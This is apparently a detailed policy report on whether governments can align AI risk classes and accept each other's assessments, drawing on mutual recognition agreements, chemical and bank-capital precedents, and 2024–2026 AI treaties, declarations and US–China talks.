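Existing estimates mostly cover the cost of complying with one law. A 2021 study for the European Commission estimated that complying with the AI Act for one product would cost a company with 50 employees €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year. In the appliedAI Institute's sample of start-ups, median total funding ranged from about €1.4 million to €2.4 million across risk classes, so the first-year cost would take 9% to 22% of it. This supports the claim that compliance is harder for small firms, but it does not show how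 much a second country's rules would add.

Companies also create some of the duplication themselves. Dhiman reports that legal, security and engineering teams often work on different frameworks separately, each keeping its own list of AI systems and register of risks. A company that merged these records would save money even if no government changed its rules.

Critics also expect companies to describe their products in ways that avoid a strict class. Companies have a clear incentive to do so, because their own descriptions help determine whether the EU's high-risk duties or Colorado's law applies. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) raises a related worry, that developers could word their documentation to get a favourable answer from a language model that checks compliance. But these opportunities don't show that companies are cheating, and even in New York researchers could not tell how many employers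 without a published audit were evading the law.

Evidence of delay is mixed. In 2023, software vendors told appliedAI that customers were very reluctant to use AI that might turn out to be high-risk. This evidence is second-hand and comes from an organisation that promotes the use of AI. The later start-up study found no sign that investors were avoiding high-risk start-ups, which had raised €7.2 million on average, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. But the funding data dates from July 2024, just before the Act entered into force, so investors may not have been thinking about it yet.

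Companies have held back AI products in Europe for other legal reasons. In 2023, Google launched its chatbot Bard there months later than in the United States, after Irish regulators raised privacy concerns. For high-risk systems, the Act may temporarily encourage companies to launch sooner, because it exempts systems already on sale when the duties begin.

There is less reason to fear that companies will move to lenient countries over a CV tool than over a frontier model. The EU's AI Act applies to systems used in the EU wherever the provider is based, and the Korean law covers activities abroad that affect the Korean market. Moving from Paris to Tokyo would therefore help a company avoid the EU's rules only if it gave up its European customers or if European inspectors could not enforce the law against a company abroad.

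False reassurance could be the most serious harm for people affected by AI. A Vietnamese seller could truthfully advertise the CV tool as "low-risk". The label would mean only that the tool was not on the list and was unlikely to deceive anyone about being AI, but a foreign employer might think somebody had checked the tool for discrimination. The mismatch between labels is well documented, but how often it misleads buyers is still conjecture. A seller could prevent most of the confusion by naming the law, the class and the assessor, as in "low-risk under Vietnamese law, classified by the provider".

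### The case for different rules

Countries sometimes have good reason to class the same system differently. Vietnam's list has a sector for ethnicity and religion, which the EU's lacks, while the EU's has areas for employment and border control. Governments worry about different risks, and their citizens may want protection from different things. A single list would have to include either every country's concerns, which would burden companies everywhere, or only the concerns they all share, which would leave some people with less protection than they have now.

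Countries' institutions differ too. A government with strong regulators for medicine, transport and finance may gain little from a separate class for high-risk AI, and Japan's approach is roughly to do without one. A country with weak sector regulators may need one law that covers everything, and might end up with no effective rules if it copied the first country.

Different rules could also help researchers learn which ones work. By 2029, CV-screening tools should be on sale in the EU, which requires technical files, in Colorado, which requires notices, and in Japan, which has no special class for them. Researchers could compare how often equally qualified applicants from different groups get interviews in each place. They would have to allow for differences in labour markets and discrimination law, but they would learn more than if every country had adopted the same untested rule.

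That benefit depends on keeping rules in force long enough to study them. Colorado repealed its original AI law before it applied to anyone, so lawmakers elsewhere learned that it was hard to put into practice but not whether it would have reduced discrimination. Researchers also need comparable data. If one country reports the selection rates of all applicants and another leaves out those whose sex is unknown, researchers will learn little about either rule.

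The remaining argument is that countries may align their rules too early. Faveri and colleagues note that copying existing rules makes regulation simpler but entrenches those rules, while new ones can improve on them. The EU's experience supports this. Within two years of the AI Act's entry into force, lawmakers had postponed its main duties, rewritten its definition of a safety component and added a ban. If ten other countries had adopted the 2024 text by treaty, the EU might have needed the consent of all ten to correct it.

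These arguments support letting countries choose their own classes and duties, at least for ordinary uses such as hiring. They do not support using several definitions of an error rate or formats for the same test report, because nobody learns anything from those differences. They are also much weaker for the most capable models. If one country's lax rules allow an unfair CV tool, most of the harm falls on applicants there, and other countries can learn from it, but if they allow a company to release a model that helps people make biological weapons, the harm may reach every country before anyone can compare results.

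## How one country comes to accept another's assessment

Countries can accept one another's checks on AI systems without adopting the same risk classes. Under a mutual recognition agreement, an assessor in the exporting country checks a product against the importing country's rules. Suppose a South Korean company wants to sell a camera system in the EU that identifies people at a distance, a use for which the AI Act can require assessment by a notified body. With an agreement in place, a laboratory in Seoul could assess the system against the European requirements, and European authorities would accept its certificate.

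*The contribution of mutual recognition to international regulatory co-operation* (Correia de Brito, Kauffmann and Pelkmans, 2016), written for the OECD, counted more than 130 mutual recognition agreements. They most often cover telecoms equipment, electronics and inspections of medicine factories. Governments seldom report whether the agreements work, so most of the detailed evidence comes from the 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States.

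### From scope to suspension

The Trade Compliance Center's *European Union Mutual Recognition Agreement*, a US government copy of the 1998 text, sets out the steps.

The *scope* comes first. A general framework applies only to sectors that have their own annex, which lists the products, laws and authorities involved. A German laboratory that tests a telephone for the American market has to use the American requirements, because the two sides do not accept each other's standards.

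The exporting side then *designates* its assessors, since it is better placed to supervise them. It sends their names to the importing side, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose each one. If the importing side produces evidence that an assessor is not competent, the assessor stays off the list, and a joint committee can order a check. Each side has one vote on the committee, and decisions must be unanimous.

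The next stage is *confidence-building*, a trial period in which regulators study each other's systems and see how the assessors perform. The duty to accept results begins only if the trial succeeds.

The importing side still sets its own level of protection after accepting the other's assessments, and it can take an unsafe product off the market at once, as long as it explains why within 15 days. The exporting side must keep auditing its assessors, and both sides must normally give 60 days' notice of changes to their rules.

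If one side loses confidence in a listed assessor, it can seek a suspension. It must give its reasons in writing, and the assessor can reply. A committee for the sector has ten days to settle the matter, and the joint committee has another ten. If they can't agree, the assessor is suspended. One side can therefore suspend an assessor in about 20 days without the other's consent, although listing a contested assessor requires both sides to agree.

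Certificates that an assessor issued before it was suspended normally remain valid, though a regulator can reject them on grounds such as safety. This default would be risky for AI, because an assessor that overlooked a dangerous flaw in one model may have used the same inadequate test on all the others. An AI agreement should therefore require someone to review the suspended assessor's earlier certificates.

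### The legal basis

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade requires members to accept foreign assessments whenever possible, but only if they are satisfied that the foreign procedure gives as much assurance as their own. This leaves a sceptical regulator plenty of room to refuse. The agreement also encourages members to negotiate mutual recognition.

The same agreement tells members to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist, unless the standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A country could therefore ask why the EU wrote its own standard on quality management for AI when ISO/IEC 42001 already existed. The European Commission could point to its finding that 42001 treats risk differently from the AI Act. ICC, the business group, would like mutual recognition mechanisms for AI standards too.

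The agreement covers goods, so it clearly applies to a lift with an AI safety component. An online chatbot is probably a service, and the WTO has separate, looser rules for services.

The AI Act has its own provisions on foreign assessors. The European Commission's *Recital 127*, from its online guide to the Act, cites the WTO agreement and says the Commission should pursue mutual recognition agreements with other countries. Recitals explain a law but do not create duties. The binding rule is in the European Commission's *Article 39*, which allows an assessor from outside the EU to do the work of a notified body if the EU has an agreement with its country and the assessor either meets the same requirements as European bodies or ensures "an equivalent level of compliance".

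This would help only some companies, because providers can assess most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list themselves. A Korean company selling software to rank job applicants, for example, doesn't need a notified body. Article 39 mainly matters for biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices. Notified bodies have no role in the Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the article gives the EU no basis for accepting a foreign audit of a frontier model.

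### Switzerland's missing AI chapter

None of the EU's mutual recognition agreements is known to cover the AI Act. Switzerland would be the obvious country to start with, because it already has an agreement with the EU for 20 product sectors and has matched many of its product rules to European ones. The Federal Office of Communications' *Overview of artificial intelligence regulation* (2025), a report to the Swiss government, found that the AI Act affects 12 of these sectors, including lifts, toys and medical devices, but that the agreement does not cover the Act's requirements.

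A Swiss assessor can certify an ordinary lift for both the Swiss and EU markets. If AI controls the lift's doors, the manufacturer may need a second assessment from a body in the EU once the high-risk duties for products begin in August 2028. It would also need a representative in the EU to take on some of its legal obligations. Manufacturers would avoid these requirements only if Switzerland brought its product rules into line with the AI Act and the two sides extended their agreement.

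Switzerland and the EU signed an update to their mutual recognition agreement on 2 March 2026, as part of a wider package that still needs ratification, according to MedTech Europe's *EU–Switzerland relations* (2026). Switzerland would have to keep up with EU law in the sectors covered, according to the Swiss Federal Council's factsheet *Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026). The factsheet adds that the changes do not currently require any amendment to Swiss law, which suggests that they do not yet cover the AI Act.

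The Swiss case also shows that similar rules are not enough for one country to accept another's assessments. Switzerland matched the EU's stricter rules for medical devices, but the EU has refused to update the agreement since May 2021 because of an unresolved dispute about the institutions that govern its relations with Switzerland. Swiss device makers now need an assessor and a representative in the EU. Swiss authorities have also lost access to the EU's joint market surveillance for devices, which makes it harder for them to learn about unsafe ones.

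The EU had no technical reason to stop recognising Swiss assessments. A country that depended on a partner's AI auditors could likewise lose market access and safety warnings because of an unrelated dispute. Arbitration, which the new Swiss package includes, would offer some protection. Governments could also put safety warnings in a separate agreement, so that a trade dispute would not interrupt them.

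### Recognition without a treaty

Accreditation bodies accept one another's judgements under an arrangement that does not require governments to take part. Experts from several national bodies examine another body against common international standards. If it passes, the other members treat its accreditations as equivalent to their own and re-examine it periodically.

This arrangement does not bind regulators, but they can choose to rely on it. Correia de Brito and colleagues describe several ways governments have done so. Hong Kong accepts telecoms assessors accredited under an arrangement among Asian and Pacific economies without asking for anything in return. Japan selects individual foreign assessors for a few products, and argues that this avoids the considerable cost of running an agreement. But it had approved only seven, and outsiders could not tell why it had chosen one over another.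 The EU and Canada wrote accreditation into their trade agreement to skip much of the slow work of designating assessors.

Companies have found subcontracting simpler. American laboratories have long subcontracted European certification to notified bodies in the EU, and makers of leisure boats preferred to keep these arrangements even after the 1998 agreement gave them an alternative. AI assessors could probably do something similar. A laboratory in Seoul could test Korean-language data for a European notified body, which would remain responsible for the result. This needs no treaty, and it would give the two bodies experience of each other's work before their governments began to negotiate.

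### Telephones and medical devices

In 1998 the EU and the United States applied the same framework to six sectors, so their agreement is something of a natural experiment. The table compares two of the agreement's annexes. The terms come from NIST's copy of the *U.S.-EC MRA* annexes, and the results come from Correia de Brito and colleagues.

| | Telecoms equipment | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
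| What the annex covers | Testing and certification of telephones, radio transmitters and similar equipment | Audits of manufacturers' quality systems for all devices; assessments of the product itself only for listed devices in lower US risk classes |
| Trial period | Two years | Three years, later extended by two |
| Duty to accept results | Accept them "without any further conformity assessment" | "Normally" endorse them, with a right to ask for a new inspection or evaluation |
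| Result | In operation since December 2000 | Never in operation; defunct since 2003 |

Telecoms had several advantages. Much of the equipment followed international standards and had to work with other companies' equipment anyway. Manufacturers also moved parts back and forth across borders, so a delay in certification could hold up a supply chain. By June 2001 the United States had designated 23 assessors.

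Some of the success came about because recognition became less necessary. In 1998 the EU relaxed its rules so that many telecoms manufacturers could declare their own products compliant, which made American assessors less important for access to the European market.

The two sides did not even agree on who should check medical devices. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviewed devices that European manufacturers could approve themselves, and the two sides' risk classes differed somewhat. The annex needed a 21-page table to specify which American device types it covered. Dickinson (1997) reported in *FDA Confronts Mutual Recognition Reality* that FDA and EU officials could not settle their differences in time for the planned signing.

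Under the annex, European assessors had to submit enough adequate reports during the trial, and both sides had to agree that the assessors were competent. The regulators never finished the trial. Correia de Brito and colleagues attribute the failure to different regulatory cultures, different views of risk and disagreement about how much to spend on reducing it.

Consumer groups were glad to see regulators hold back. TACD's *Briefing Paper on Mutual Recognition Agreements* (2001), from a coalition of American and European consumer organisations, called the medical-device annex unacceptable because it shifted public duties to private bodies in another country. The coalition also feared that such agreements would tie countries' rules together and make them harder to improve. Legally, the importing side kept control of its rules and could refuse a bad report. The coalition's objection is stronger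 when it comes to expertise, because a regulator that stops doing its own assessments may eventually lose the ability to recognise a bad report.

The annex on electrical safety, which covered kettles, also failed. European countries sent applications from their assessors to the US workplace safety agency, OSHA, but many of the applications were not in English. OSHA rejected some as incomplete and insisted on visiting the laboratories itself, although the annex left such visits to European authorities. The Commission considered this a breach of the agreement. Better cooperation might have solved the language problem, but the two sides had unequal reasons to cooperate, because European manufacturers could declare most of these goods safe themselves while OSHA wanted an outside certificate.

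By 2016 only two of the six annexes were working, and they covered about a fifth of the trade the negotiators had in mind. The annex on medicine factories later recovered. The two sides rewrote it in 2017, and by July 2019, 21 years after the original agreement, the FDA had recognised the inspectorates of every EU member state.

A separate agreement on ships' equipment was much easier. In 2004 the EU and the United States agreed to recognise each other's approvals for 49 types of equipment, all of which already had to meet rules from the International Maritime Organization. That year the European Commission concluded that agreements without common underlying rules were too difficult, and that it should not seek more of them with the United States.

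Even a successful agreement may save companies less than they hope. Correia de Brito and colleagues cite estimates that regulatory barriers added 19% to 23% to the cost of transatlantic trade in telecoms and similar equipment, where the agreement worked, and about 6.5% for electrical and electronic goods, where it didn't. The sectors differ in other ways, so this doesn't mean that recognition raises costs. It does suggest that most of the cost comes from designing products for different rules, and little of it from duplicate tests. If one country required a CV-screening tool to explain its decisions and another didn't, the company would still have to build the explanations, whoever audited the tool.

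### One audit for five regulators

The FDA eventually found a way to share assessments of medical device makers. In the Medical Device Single Audit Program, an approved organisation audits a manufacturer once against the requirements of every participating regulator whose market the manufacturer sells in. The FDA's *Medical Device Single Audit Program (MDSAP)* lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States as full members. These five countries ran a pilot from 2014 to 2016 and judged it successful against criteria they had set in advance.

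A manufacturer that sells in all five countries can have one audit instead of several. The FDA may use the report in place of its own routine inspection, although it still inspects for compliance with its rules on radiation from electronic products. By June 2025, 7,357 facilities were taking part in the programme, 4.2% more than a year earlier, according to Levy, Pilgrim and Loh (2026), consultants on device regulation.

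The failed annex of 1998 involved the same regulator and the same kind of product, but the programme is designed differently. It audits how a company makes its devices and does not approve the devices themselves. Regulators oversee one common pool of auditors, whereas in 1998 each side had to trust the other's choice of auditors. Each regulator still decides for itself what to do with the report, so it gives up very little by joining. Canada, the only member that requires the audit, created much of the demand by making it compulsory for all but its lowest class of device.

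The EU is only an observer in the audit programme. MedTech Europe's *Call to manufacturers* (2026) reports that European officials are still mapping EU rules to the audit and designing a combined report, and that Britain and South Korea are interested in full membership. The EU has taken more than a decade to reach this stage, even though the programme would not require it to change any of its device classes.

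A single audit would suit the companies that build frontier models. Most of the requirements they face in the EU, California and South Korea overlap, including risk assessments and plans for serious incidents. One audit team could check the shared requirements once and add a short section for each jurisdiction. Regulators could start with company procedures, as the device regulators did, but would still need another way to judge whether a particular model was safe.

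### Shared classes with different answers

In all these cases countries shared assessments and kept their own classes. Chemicals and banking show what happens when they share the classes too.

The United Nations' Globally Harmonized System, first published in 2003, defines classes of chemical hazard and the labels that go with them. Countries can choose which parts to adopt. For example, the system has four categories of flammable liquid, based mainly on the flash point, the lowest temperature at which the vapour can catch fire. The United States uses all four, while the EU leaves out the mildest, which covers flash points between 60°C and 93°C. A liquid with a flash point of 80°C is therefore classified as flammable in the United States but not in the EU, although both laws draw on the same text and nobody disputes the measurement.

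Countries also disagree about what belongs in classes they have all adopted. *Classified Chemicals in Accordance with the Globally Harmonized System of Classification and Labeling of Chemicals* (Yazid, Ta and Mokhtar, 2020) compared official lists from the EU, Japan, Malaysia and New Zealand. The lists matched on a little over half of the cancer classifications and well under half of those for harming reproduction. Authorities may rely on different studies of the same substance, or weigh the same studies differently.

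Unlike many AI systems, a chemical stays the same while officials debate its class. If they still agree on the class only about half the time, a shared definition of "high-risk AI" will not by itself produce matching lists of systems. Governments would also need to share their evidence about each system.

Banks provide a more direct test because regulators have asked several of them to assess the same loans. A bank must hold capital, money that can absorb losses, in proportion to its *risk-weighted assets*. Riskier loans get a higher weight, and large banks may estimate the risk with their own models. In 2013 the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published the results of asking 32 large banks to assess identical hypothetical loans to governments, companies and other banks.

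The banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier than others, but not on how risky they were. The committee estimated that the disagreement could move some banks' reported capital ratios by as much as two percentage points above or below a 10% benchmark, though most banks were closer to it. A bank with €10 billion of capital and €100 billion of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10%. With the same capital and loans, a more cautious bank that weighted the loans at €125 billion would report 8%, while a more optimistic one that weighted them at €83 billion would report about 12% and look much safer.

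In 2017 the committee restricted banks' use of their own models and agreed on a floor. Once the floor applies in full, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't be lower than 72.5% of the figure from a standard method that all banks can use. If the standard method gives €100 billion, the bank must count at least €72.5 billion, even if its own model produces a lower figure.

AI regulators could copy both the test and the remedy. When government institutes compare their results on the same models, they could check whether they agree on the ranking, on the level of danger, or on neither. If they agreed only on the ranking, they would struggle to apply a common threshold, because one institute might rate a model "dangerous" while another rated it "nearly dangerous". To limit the effect of such disagreements, regulators could require at least a basic set of safeguards for any model above an agreed amount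 of training compute, even if its developer's own tests put it in a lower class. This crude rule would sometimes be too strict, but a developer could not avoid it by choosing a test that made its model look less dangerous.

### How far AI meets the conditions

Recognition has worked best for products that stay the same after testing. Under the telecoms annex, if a manufacturer modified a telephone during the trial period, assessors were to repeat only the procedures needed to confirm that it still complied. But the importing authority had up to six weeks to issue its approval after receiving a report. Under the same deadline, approval for an AI model updated every month could arrive after a new version had replaced the one the laboratory tested.

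The AI Act offers a partial solution. It requires providers to repeat an assessment after a substantial change, but exempts changes to a learning system if the provider planned them and described them in the original assessment. A foreign regulator would still need a way to find out when a provider had gone beyond those changes, such as a rule requiring providers to report each update.

The rules also have to be reasonably stable. The 1998 annex on leisure boats covered safety, and it worked until the EU revised its law to add limits on noise and emissions. It has not operated since 2006. AI rules are still changing quickly, as the early amendment of the AI Act shows. Switzerland deals with such changes by promising to follow EU law as it is revised. A small neighbour may accept that in return for access to a large market, but the United States or China would not.

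Measurement is a bigger obstacle. Two laboratories that measure the power of a radio transmitter should get nearly the same figure, and if they don't, they can find out why. AI has few measures that reliable. According to iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*, a European technical report lists metrics, data quality and the practical meaning of basic terms among the unsolved problems. One of the four main lessons Faveri and colleagues draw from other industries is to agree early on definitions and measurements. Governments could begin with narrow measures that are already fairly clear, such as error rates in face recognition.

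Countries also accept each other's assessments more readily when their regulators are similar, but even close partners make exceptions. Australia and New Zealand generally let any product that is legal in one country be sold in the other, which goes much further than accepting test results. Yet they permanently exempt medicines and medical devices, hazardous substances, road vehicles and gas appliances. Mistakes with these products can kill people, and the two countries exempt them even though they trust each other about as much as any two countries do. High-risk AI would probably be among the last products that most governments agreed to recognise.

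Correia de Brito and colleagues expect recognition to be easier in new fields, where regulators have not yet become attached to their own procedures. The FDA had already reviewed devices for decades when European officials asked it to accept their procedures. Most AI regulators have not assessed anything yet, so they could still design their procedures together. This will become harder once each country has trained its assessors and companies have paid to meet its requirements.

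Regulators have come to trust one another mostly by watching each other work. The 1998 annex on medical devices provided for joint training and observed inspections, and accreditation bodies visit each other regularly. AI regulators could do the same during a trial period, before either side had to accept the other's assessments. Joint inspections would be cheap for recruitment software, but for frontier models they would be hindered by the secrecy that makes audits between rival states hard.

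Mutual recognition agreements also serve a narrower purpose than an agreement on dangerous AI would need to. Correia de Brito and colleagues observe that existing agreements have little or nothing to do with managing global risks. They help exporters, and some mistakes are tolerable because the importing country can recall a bad product, such as a faulty telephone. Nobody can recall an AI model once its weights are on the internet.

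For frontier models, governments may prefer an agreement closer to the medical-device annex than to the telecoms one. Telecoms regulators promised to accept results without checking them again, which is sensible when an error means a bad telephone connection. Under the medical-device annex, the importing side would normally have endorsed a report but could have asked for another evaluation if it found specific evidence of a problem. The same right would make an AI agreement slower and less useful to companies, but it would let a government rely on a foreign audit without making its citizens' safety depend on a single auditor's judgement.

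## What governments have agreed, and whether shared classes are within reach

By December 2026, governments had negotiated a treaty on AI and signed several declarations, but none of the main texts sorts AI systems into common risk classes or sets a common numerical threshold. They contain more modest measures: general duties, a questionnaire for companies, and promises to compare test results and warn one another about incidents.

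### The Council of Europe's treaty

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU were among the first to sign, and Canada and Japan followed in 2025, but China has not signed. The treaty does not bind signatories until they ratify it.

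Article 16 of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (2024) requires each party to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures should reflect how severe and likely the harm is. Each party must also consider whether to ban some uses, but may decide not to. The EU can meet these duties through the AI Act's risk tiers, while Japan could meet them without using tiers.

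The treaty applies fully to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each party may apply the treaty's duties or address the risks in another appropriate way. National security and most research and development before release are exempt. The treaty therefore largely doesn't cover a frontier model while a company is training it.

The Council's AI committee adopted HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing these risks, in November 2024. Under this method, a benefits agency that wants to use software to flag possible fraud would first study the context to decide whether the software needs a full assessment. It would then consult the people the software could affect, assess the possible harms, and write a plan to reduce them.

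To assess a harm, the agency considers how serious it would be, how many people it would affect, whether it could be reversed, and how likely it is. If the software wrongly stopped payments to 200 families, the agency could repay the money, but it couldn't undo an eviction that followed. HUDERIA sets no score at which the software becomes high-risk, so two agencies could agree on all these facts and still rate it differently. But they would set out their reasoning in the same order, which a foreign official could check more easily than a rating alone.

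### The G7's questionnaire

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, agreed on the Hiroshima Process, a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The OECD added a reporting framework in February 2025. Companies answer the same questions about topics such as risk assessment, security and incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. About 20 organisations took part in the first round, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, but no Chinese developer did.

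One question in the questionnaire is about how the company defines or classifies risks. The answers make each company's classes easier to find, but do not make them more alike. Another question is about whether the company uses independent experts to assess risks, and a company can answer "no" and still complete the questionnaire. The OECD does not audit the answers.

### The September call and the Paris declaration

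The Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* on 21 September 2026. By then, leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries had signed it, as had the president of the European Commission. The leaders of Norway and Finland headed the list, which also included signatories from Germany, Canada, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, France, Britain and Japan had not signed, though the list remained open to others.

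The signatories want mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. They also ask UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They don't say where the thresholds should be or who would decide whether a model had crossed one, and they set no deadline.

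On 9 November, President Emmanuel Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced a second declaration. It is more detailed than the September call, but fewer countries signed it. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway as signatories. All but France had already signed the September call. Ten companies also signed the second declaration, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral AI.

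Official copies disagree about the signatories. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed three more countries, Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain, and left out one company, Sakana AI. But Ziegler (2026), in *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu*, reports that Japan's prime minister called for closer cooperation but did not sign. The safest count is the six countries that appear on both lists.

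The wording differs too. The Dutch copy and the host's own version, Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), list "verification" among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian copy omits the word. The omission doesn't change anyone's commitments, because the passage only describes the discussion, but verification is the part that rival states would find hardest to accept.

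The signatories promise a shared framework for evaluating frontier models, with common technical standards and a public repository of results. They also agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. A standard format would fix some of the problems researchers found in New York's hiring audits, where each auditor reported results differently.

The audit commitment gets weaker as the text becomes more specific. All signatories commit to safety standards that national authorities have "established or recognized", with credible third-party evaluation. The word "recognized" is useful because it would let a country accept a foreign standard. But the paragraph on developers only has them support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in line with existing arrangements. A company could reasonably claim it was already doing this.

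The developers' promise to be able to shut down their models is firmer. It covers models in training and in internal use, which most product law would not cover. But the declaration doesn't specify what would oblige a company to shut a model down.

*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, took part in the meeting but that the United States did not sign the declaration. China, Google and Meta did not sign it either. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak.

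| Text | Risk classes | Threshold | Outside audit | Deadline | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe treaty | None; each party grades risks itself | None | Not required, though parties need an oversight body | A report within two years of joining | China |
| HUDERIA | None; users rate each harm | None | None | None | Voluntary for everyone |
| Hiroshima reporting framework | Companies describe their own | None | Companies say whether they use outside experts | None for meeting a safety standard | Chinese developers, in the first round |
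| September call | None | Mentioned but not defined | Asks for mandatory tests and independent evaluation | None | The US, China, France, Britain and Japan, as of 21 September |
| Paris declaration | None | None | Promised, "where appropriate" for developers | None | The US, China, Google and Meta |

In the Seoul Ministerial Statement of May 2024, 27 countries and the EU said they would work on thresholds for severe risks from frontier AI and discuss proposals before a summit in France in February 2025. The declaration from that summit contained no thresholds. China signed it, but the United States and Britain refused.

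### What Washington and Beijing want

President Donald Trump opposes international rules on AI. In September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). He opposed global regulation again at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). But his officials have been willing to discuss narrow measures directly with China.

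Xi Jinping, China's president, speaks more warmly of cooperation and says AI must stay under human control. China also wants to be free to catch up. In July it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. Roytburg reports that one founding member, Pakistan, told the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". The remark clearly alluded to American export controls on chips, which China wants loosened.

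The state-run China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) welcomed talks with the United States but called it contradictory to promote cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened those restrictions again.

Washington replies that the restrictions are themselves a safety measure, because it doesn't trust China to lead in AI. Some leaders of American AI companies agree. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing development but also called a Chinese lead a grave danger. Each side therefore sees the other's safety policy as an attempt to win.

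### The incident channel

The United States and China have still agreed to talk about AI. Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue in May (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). On 20 September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security. Days later, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to set up the dialogue and an incident channel (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

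The American and Chinese governments describe their agreement slightly differently, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both. The White House calls the forum the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The Chinese text says the next exchange will be "in November", and the American text says "by November". Since the two governments use different names even for the technology, they will need to be careful when they define an incident.

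In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents to report, or what to do after an alert. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that China's public summary did not mention testing, and that neither government had announced a separate date for the November round.

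It's unclear whether officials held that round, but Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to set up minimum guardrails and discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. The next day, Bessent said both leaders had agreed that a human must be involved in any major military action. AsiaOne's account of his remarks, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions neither a separate dialogue session nor progress on the channel, so the presidents' conversation may have been the whole exchange. They planned to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

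The military promise doesn't require risk classes, but compliance would be very hard to check. A foreign government can't tell from outside whether a person approved an attack or how long that person spent on the decision.

China's commerce ministry says the September AI talks with the US took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026)). That gives the talks a regular schedule and senior officials, but a tariff dispute could interrupt them, just as a dispute over institutions ended the EU's recognition of Swiss medical-device assessments.

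### The EU and countries that can't test models

The EU already has risk classes in law, so it has little reason to negotiate new ones. It signed the Council of Europe's treaty, which it can implement largely through the AI Act, and the Commission's president signed the September call. Because foreign assessors must apply European requirements, the EU is in effect offering its classes to anyone willing to adopt them, but the United States won't copy the AI Act because its president opposes it.

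Most countries have no institute that can test a frontier model, so they depend on tests done elsewhere. A special summit on AI safety in Barbados in November discussed their situation. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados wanted every country to have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI models.

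Shared chips would help with testing open models, whose weights anyone can download. They wouldn't help much with a closed American model, because testers would still need the company's permission and experienced staff. Sharing audit results could save money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that the most basic kind of frontier audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If 100 governments each paid for one, they would spend $30 million to $60 million on a single model. One audit that they all trusted would cost a hundredth of that. Getting them all to trust the same audit is difficult, which is why these countries want a say in how the testers work.

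At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for a global framework on AI risks, with credible independent oversight, within a year. The next day he told the Security Council that the framework meant common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He wants governments to use two existing UN bodies: a dialogue in which every country has a voice, and a scientific panel that gives them all the same evidence.

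A year is very little time to negotiate shared classes. The Council of Europe's committee took about two years to negotiate a treaty that leaves most details to its parties, and Europe's first AI standard came out five years after its committee began work. By November 2027, governments could probably agree on definitions, a reporting form and a process for choosing thresholds. It would be surprising if the United States and China both accepted a detailed set of tests by then.

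Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards in 2027 to the G20, which includes both the United States and China.

### Certifying governments instead of models

Any wider agreement needs a way to deal with countries that ignore it. The best-developed proposal is *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) by Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues. They suggest that an international organisation certify jurisdictions, meaning states and their regulators, instead of individual companies or models.

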